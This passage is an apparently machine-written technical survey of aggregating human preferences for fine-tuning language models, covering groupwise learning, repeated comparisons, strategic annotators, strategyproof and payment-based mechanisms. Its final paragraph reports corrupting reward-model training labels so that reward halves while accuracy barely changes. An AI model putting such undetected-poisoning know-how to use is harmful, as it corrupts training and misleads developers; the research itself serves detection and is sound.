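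If groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning separately on each one. A user who is both over 60 and a parent, however, belongs to two groups but gets one lottery. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group could create as many as 2^K learning problems for K groups, each with little data. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), the method that Brodkey and colleagues propose, instead keeps one lottery and one weight per group. Each new user makes a single comparison:

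1. The method mixes the lotteries of the user's groups according to their weights.
2. It draws one answer from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and the user picks one.
3. In each of the user's groups, the lottery shifts towards the winner and away from the loser, and the group's weight rises if its lottery did better than the mixture.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With T users and m answers, with probability at least 1 − δ, no fixed lottery beats this policy within group k by an average margin of more than

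ε_k = 8√(RH/(Tp_k)) + 8RH/(Tp_k).

Here p_k is the group's share of the population, R is m − 1, and H is roughly the KL limit plus 2 log K plus log(1/δ). If the compared pairs are drawn uniformly instead, R rises to m(m − 1)/2. The number of users required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. With four answers, six groups, a smallest share of 10%, a KL limit of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.1 requires about 1.9 million users. Increasing the number of groups to 600 would raise this to about 3.8 million, as would halving the smallest share.

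Combined with the margin, the linear inequality guarantees each group an average utility of at least the optimal fraction ℓ/L of its benchmark, minus 2ε_k/β. If developers also want a guarantee for the whole population, they must include it as one of the groups. Brodkey and colleagues show why with three equally common types of user who all value A at 1 and B at 0. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives A only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 in the population, because type 2 counts towards both groups' averages.

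The bound improves considerably for groups whose members agree. Let Res_k be the average utility that members of group k would get from their own favourite answers, minus the utility of the group's best shared lottery. Applying the same inequality to each person's shortfall from their favourite shows that, apart from sampling error, the group loses at most

(L/ℓ − 1) · Res_k.

Suppose β = 5, favourites are worth 0.90 on average and the best shared lottery is worth 0.88. The loss is then at most 0.03, so the group gets at least 0.85, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.35. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, distortion approaches 1. A tight KL limit can make Res_k large even when members agree.

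Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person and measured welfare on held-out ratings. The six groups were everyone and five groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. Average worst-group distortion was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Average worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning.

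Serving the coffees at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, so most of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning came from avoiding harm to subgroups. Nash learning raised the population's average welfare but left several subgroups worse off than random choice did. For the sky answers, random choice gave a worst-group distortion of 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

The main experiments assumed perfectly reliable choices, for which the theoretical bound is infinite, so the results are far better than the worst case but don't test the theorem. When the simulated choices followed the BTL model with β = 4, GLHF kept its lead over Nash learning, by 1.09 to 1.27 on the coffees. The theory would be of little use for a study of this size anyway, because with about 3,000 users the guaranteed margin for the whole population is about 0.84, and no margin can exceed 1. The researchers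 also chose the coffee groups by judgement after some exposure to the data. Four coffees are also much easier to compare exhaustively than the possible answers of a language model.

### One comparison per person or many

The lower bound on distortion depends on each person making only a few comparisons. Gölz and colleagues note that if each person compared every pair many times independently, the results would reveal that person's utilities up to an added constant. That is enough to rank answers by average utility, so distortion would fall to 1.

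Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many times each person must repeat a comparison for the data to rank two answers by average utility. Let p be the probability that a given person picks A over B on a given task. One comparison per person reveals only the population average of p, while d comparisons also reveal the averages of p², p³ and so on up to p^d. No finite number of these averages exactly determines the average difference in utility, which is the average of log(p/(1 − p))/β. For any d, two populations can produce the same data but have opposite rankings of A and B by average utility. The largest gap in average utility for which this can happen shrinks exponentially with d, so ranking answers whose averages differ by at least Δ takes on the order of log(1/Δ) repetitions.

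A method that achieves this order uses the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The probability that A wins k times in a row is p^k, so d comparisons per person are enough to estimate the first d terms. In the earlier two-answer example, the true average difference is −1.2, but one comparison per person gives an estimate of +0.06. The estimate is still slightly positive with eight comparisons per person. With nine it turns negative, so the ranking is right, but the size of the estimate is still badly wrong.

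The constant factor on the logarithm depends heavily on β. For Δ = 0.01, the proof for this method uses about 18 repetitions at β = 1 but about 640 at β = 5. A better method might need far fewer, since the lower bound falls much faster with d. Aiyer and Shao also give a version that stops after a random number of comparisons and gives later terms more weight to compensate. The average number of comparisons per person then stays constant as Δ shrinks, though some people must still answer many times. In one simulation, the average never exceeded 2.24.

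Real data rarely contain such repetitions. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 data set from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare language models. It has about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user. Asking people the same question repeatedly may not help, because the theory treats each answer as an independent random draw, and someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it provides no more information in a hundred comparisons than in one.

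Estimating a reward for each party, as Zhong and colleagues do, partly avoids this problem. A linear reward links a party's choices on different pairs, so varied questions can replace repeated ones. With enough comparisons from every party, developers can recover each party's reward differences and rank answers by their average reward across parties. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns people who each answer too few questions to reveal their own preferences.

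The problem arises again when a party is a group whose members disagree and each annotator answers only once or twice. GLHF allows such disagreement but loses a factor of L/ℓ as a result. It also gives different groups different answers, so it doesn't choose one policy for everyone.

Even unlimited, independent comparisons from every person leave some quantities unknown. Aiyer and Shao assume that β is known and the same for everyone. If β differs between people, someone who chooses more consistently still looks like someone who cares more, which is also a problem under the utilitarian rule. The level of each person's utility also remains unknown, and distortion depends on it. If two answers have average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, a policy that chooses the worse one gets half the achievable utility. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities for both answers changes no comparison, but the same policy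 then gets 86%.

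## When parties misreport their preferences

The guarantees so far assume that every party answers honestly. Estimating each party's reward separately gives parties a reason to misreport, because each estimate enters the objective directly. Suppose two parties' true reward differences between answers A and B are +1 and −2. The average is −0.5, so the utilitarian rule picks B. If the first party is honest, it chooses A in 73% of its comparisons. If it always chooses A, the likelihood keeps rising with the estimated difference, so the estimate rises to the developer's cap on rewards, say 5. The average becomes +1.5 and the rule picks A, which raises the first party's true reward by 1 and lowers the second's by 2.

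The second party can respond in the same way. The estimates are then +5 and −5, the answers tie, and the developer loses the information about how strong each party's preference is, which separate estimation was meant to provide.

Parties can also manipulate pooling, as Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out for the Borda count, but pooling limits how much a party can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one party prefers A by 1, each of many others prefers B by 0.3, and each provides the same number of comparisons. If everyone is honest, the first party outweighs three of the others under either method. If it always chooses A, it outweighs six under pooling and sixteen under separate estimation.

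### Lies that defeat existing rules

A procedure is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this property for linear rewards and a fixed set of comparisons. In their model, each party picks a set of weights, which may or may not be its true ones, and answers as the BTL model predicts for those weights. It wants the final policy to have a high expected reward by its true weights. They do not let parties alter individual answers afterwards, because that would make it harder to distinguish manipulation from correcting noise. The distinction is already unclear, since a careful annotator in the opening example who always picks the answer they think better has the same effect as a liar.

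Zhong and colleagues propose a pessimistic algorithm that maximises the parties' average reward under the least favourable rewards still consistent with the data, and a party can gain by misreporting its preferences to it. Suppose answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has features (3/4, 0). Party 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and party 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer a is worth 1/2 to each party, while b is worth 3/4 to party 1 and nothing to party 2, so if both are honest, a wins by a total of 1 to 3/4. But party 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature by reporting (1, −1). Its reported reward for a then falls to 0, and b wins by a total of 3/4 to 1/2. Party 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and party 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the example assumes unlimited data and therefore no estimation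 error.

The same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off party. If party 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), the rule chooses a when both parties report honestly, and each party gets 1/2. After the lie, party 1 appears to get nothing from a, and the rule switches to b. The Nash rule also switches to b in the first example. With 1 added to each reward, the lie lowers a's product from 2.25 to 1.5, below b's 1.75.

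Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can eliminate almost all of the achievable welfare under the pessimistic algorithm. In a version of their example, ten parties each get about 0.5 from answer a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Answer b also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh party claims to value that feature as strongly as the cap allows, b's reported total rises to just above a's, so the algorithm picks b and the true total falls from 5 to 0.01. The liar needs detailed knowledge of the features and of the other parties' preferences. The lie also works only if the other ten are honest, because a would win if even one of them exaggerated to the same cap.

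### The price of strict strategyproofness

According to the same paper, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/M of the best achievable average welfare with M parties, even with unlimited data. The proof treats answers as candidates in an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that when three or more candidates can win, a deterministic voting rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Suppose one of ten parties is the dictator and values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The dictatorship chooses A, which gives an average welfare of 0.1, although B would give 0.999.

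The paper's extension to randomised policies is less convincing. It assumes that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to a fixed pair of answers, but some rules are neither. For example, the developer could draw one party at random and let it name either one answer or two. If the party names one, the policy gives that answer 90% of the time and a fixed default otherwise. If it names two, the policy gives each half the time. Nobody gains by lying, because the options offered don't depend on what anyone reports. In the paper's test case, each party values its own favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.99 and everything else at about 0, so whichever party is drawn names its favourite and the compromise. With ten parties, average welfare is then about 0.55, compared with 0.1 if the drawn party simply gets its favourite.

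The 1/M limit still holds for randomised policies, for a simpler reason. Multiplying all of a party's rewards by a thousand doesn't change which policies it prefers, so a strategyproof rule can't favour the party for claiming higher stakes. Suppose each of ten parties wants a different answer and values the rest at 0. At least one party then gets its answer at most 10% of the time. If that party's stakes are a thousand times everyone else's, the rule still can't choose that party's answer more often, so it achieves only about a tenth of the possible welfare.

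Wojtowicz and colleagues describe strategyproof rules more generally, as exactly those that give each party its favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on the other parties' reports. They note that nobody has found an explicit list of all such rules, even for lotteries over finitely many answers. For models that choose between two answers to each question, they identify a practical family of rules in which the parties vote separately on every question. Only the direction of a party's preference counts, so exaggeration has no effect. These rules share a drawback with pooling. In the earlier population with a 60–40 split, a majority vote picks A, although B has the higher average reward. Unlike Kleine Buening and colleagues, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the parties report their weights directly, so their results do not cover errors in estimating rewards from comparisons.

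Another response is to allow some manipulation but limit its benefits. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) bounds how much a group can gain in equilibrium when all groups misreport strategically. The guarantee defines a group's utility as the probability that the policy gives the group's top choice, so it does not account for the group's preferences about other options.

### Taking the median instead of the average

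Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that replaces the average with the median and is approximately strategyproof under further assumptions. If three parties' differences between A and B are +1, −1 and −2, both the average and the median favour B. If the first party claims +5 instead, the average rises to +0.67, which favours A, but the median stays at −1.

Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

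1. Estimate each party's weights from its own comparisons by maximum likelihood, with an error radius around the estimate.
2. For every combination of weights within these radii, take the median across parties separately for each feature.
3. Score each policy by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The key assumption is that the average features the policies can produce form a box (a hyperrectangle), so a policy can set each feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature as high as possible if the parties' median weight on it is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. In effect, the parties vote on each feature separately. A party that likes a feature already counts on the positive side, so exaggerating can't change the result, and pretending to dislike the feature can only hurt that party.

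Language models are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, since features such as length and detail tend to rise together. Without it, a party can gain by misreporting its weights when the median is used, even if the estimates are perfect. For example, answers a and b from before have features (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), and three parties have weights (3, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2). The median weights are (1, 1), which favour a. The first party slightly prefers b, by 2.25 to 2. If it reports (3, 0), the median weights become (1, 0), and b wins.

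When the assumption holds, estimation errors can still change the sign of a median, so honesty is only approximately optimal. With high probability, party i gains at most an amount of order

κ_i · √(d/n)

from misreporting, apart from logarithmic factors. The number κ_i is a coverage constant for the policy that party i's comparisons cover worst. The usual guarantees need good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie could lead to any policy, so the data must cover them all.

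This can require a lot of data. Suppose there are 1,000 features, feature vectors have length at most 1, and the corners of the box reach that length. Then κ_i is at least about 16, and ensuring that a party gains at most 0.1 by lying takes about 25 million comparisons per party, ignoring constants.

For the policy itself, the paper bounds suboptimality by a sum of two terms, of order

√(d/M) + M · C\* · √(d/n),

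where C\* is the largest coverage constant of the best policy across the parties' data. The same bound holds if parties exaggerate their weights without changing the signs. The first term is the difference between the median and the average, and the second comes from estimation error. With 1,000 features, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes 100,000 parties. Even if C\* is 1, the second term then requires 10¹⁵ comparisons from each. The factor of M probably overstates the requirement, because the median weight on a feature can't move further than the largest error in any one party's weight.

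The first term has a more basic problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the parties' weights as independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and conclude that the median approaches the average as parties are added. This is true for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. In the population with the 60–40 split, the median difference stays at +2 and the average at −1.2 however many parties there are. The claim that the method converges to the best policy therefore requires a symmetric distribution, which would rule out strong minorities.

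*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) finds a different weakness in the median when feedback arrives over many rounds. Even if everyone is honest and one worker's reports are always accurate, the median never gives that worker full weight, and its total loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper also proves that Hedge, a standard alternative that gives more weight to workers with small past errors, encourages workers with strong preferences to exaggerate.

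### Charging for influence

Park and colleagues instead use payments to make honest reporting optimal. Each party reports a probability for every answer, which they call a probabilistic opinion, and the rule introduced earlier combines the reports into one distribution. Without payments, this rule can be very easy to manipulate. In their example, one party gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and everyone else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The most egalitarian version of the rule takes the smallest probability reported for each answer and rescales these to sum to one, so A gets a probability of one third. If the first party instead reports about 0.87 for A, A gets the 0.6 that party wanted, regardless of how many others disagree.

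In their model, a party wants the combined distribution to be close to its own opinion. If p_i is its true opinion, P is the list of all reports, x(P) is the combined distribution, d is a measure of distance and c_i is the payment, party i's utility is

u_i = −d(p_i, x(P)) − c_i(P).

The rule picks the distribution x that minimises the total distance to the reported opinions, Σ_j d(P_j, x). Party i then pays for the harm it does to the others:

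c_i(P) = Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, x(P)) − min_x Σ_{j≠i} d(P_j, x).

This is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. The second term of the payment doesn't depend on party i's report, so party i only has to minimise its own true distance plus everyone else's reported distance. If party i reports honestly, the rule minimises exactly that sum, so party i can't do better by lying.

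Suppose three parties give A probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and distance is the squared difference in the probability of A. The rule then takes the average. The first party's options are:

| Report | Combined probability of A | Distance from true opinion | Payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

Exaggerating brings the outcome closer to what the party wants, but the extra payment outweighs the benefit.

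Park and colleagues prove that each of their rules for combining opinions minimises the total distance between the parties' opinions and the combined distribution, given a suitable measure of distance. For the geometric mean, the distance is the KL divergence of the combined distribution from the party's opinion. Taking the divergence in the opposite direction gives the ordinary average. The mechanism maximises welfare in the sense that it minimises this total distance. This welfare excludes the payments, and it isn't the average reward used in earlier sections. A party that an answer would badly harm counts no more than one with the same opinion and little at stake.

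The utility model is also questionable. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.6 may want a model that always answers A, not one that does so 60% of the time, and should then report 1.0. The mechanism also assumes a known exchange rate between distance and money. If the first party in the table cares four times as much about distance, relative to money, as the mechanism assumes, its best report is again 1.0, so wealthy parties could buy influence.

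### How well the assumptions fit annotators

Most annotators are paid for their work and are unlikely to agree to pay to express a preference. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax them or that a large company could adjust their pay. A flat fee wouldn't change the incentives, because it doesn't depend on the report. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) proposes charging groups for their influence on training. A group can report that it is indifferent, which leaves the outcome unchanged, and pay nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, an older approach that uses payments to elicit honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check them against.

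Whether annotators care about the final policy probably depends on who they are. With 1,000 parties, if one party raises its estimate from +1 to +5, the average changes by only 0.004, so a contract worker has little reason to misreport. A company, government or campaign group that supplies feedback for many people has more influence and more at stake. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic agents once they understand how their answers are combined. But some lies require little understanding of the method, since anyone can guess that always choosing A will help A.

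Neither mechanism prevents collusion, because both guarantees cover only a party that misreports alone. Suppose two parties give A a probability of 0.6 and a third gives it 0.2. Under the payment rule in the table, honest reports cost each of the first two 0.027. If both report 0.73, the cost falls to 0.018 each, and the outcome moves further from the third party's opinion.

A party can manipulate both the median and the payment method by registering several times, just as it can sway an average. If the party with a difference of +1 in the three-party median example registers as three parties, the median changes from −1 to +1. In the payment example, the first party cuts its total cost from 0.107 to 0.067 by registering a second time with the same honest opinion. Developers would need to verify identities and decide in advance how much weight each organisation gets.

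The available evidence about annotators concerns unreliable answers more than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two RLHF data sets and found that inconsistency was systematic and biased in particular directions. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such inconsistency could look like manipulation in the data, but the paper attributes it to people who have no settled opinion or who form one on the spot.

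*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people failed to notice 91% of the cases where the experimenter had secretly swapped their preference. Strategyproofness compares an honest report with a dishonest one, and that comparison means little if a person has no stable preference to report. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Halving the reward signal required corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels, but the models' standard accuracy score barely changed. A developer who monitored only that score could therefore miss a large amount of false feedback, deliberate or not.
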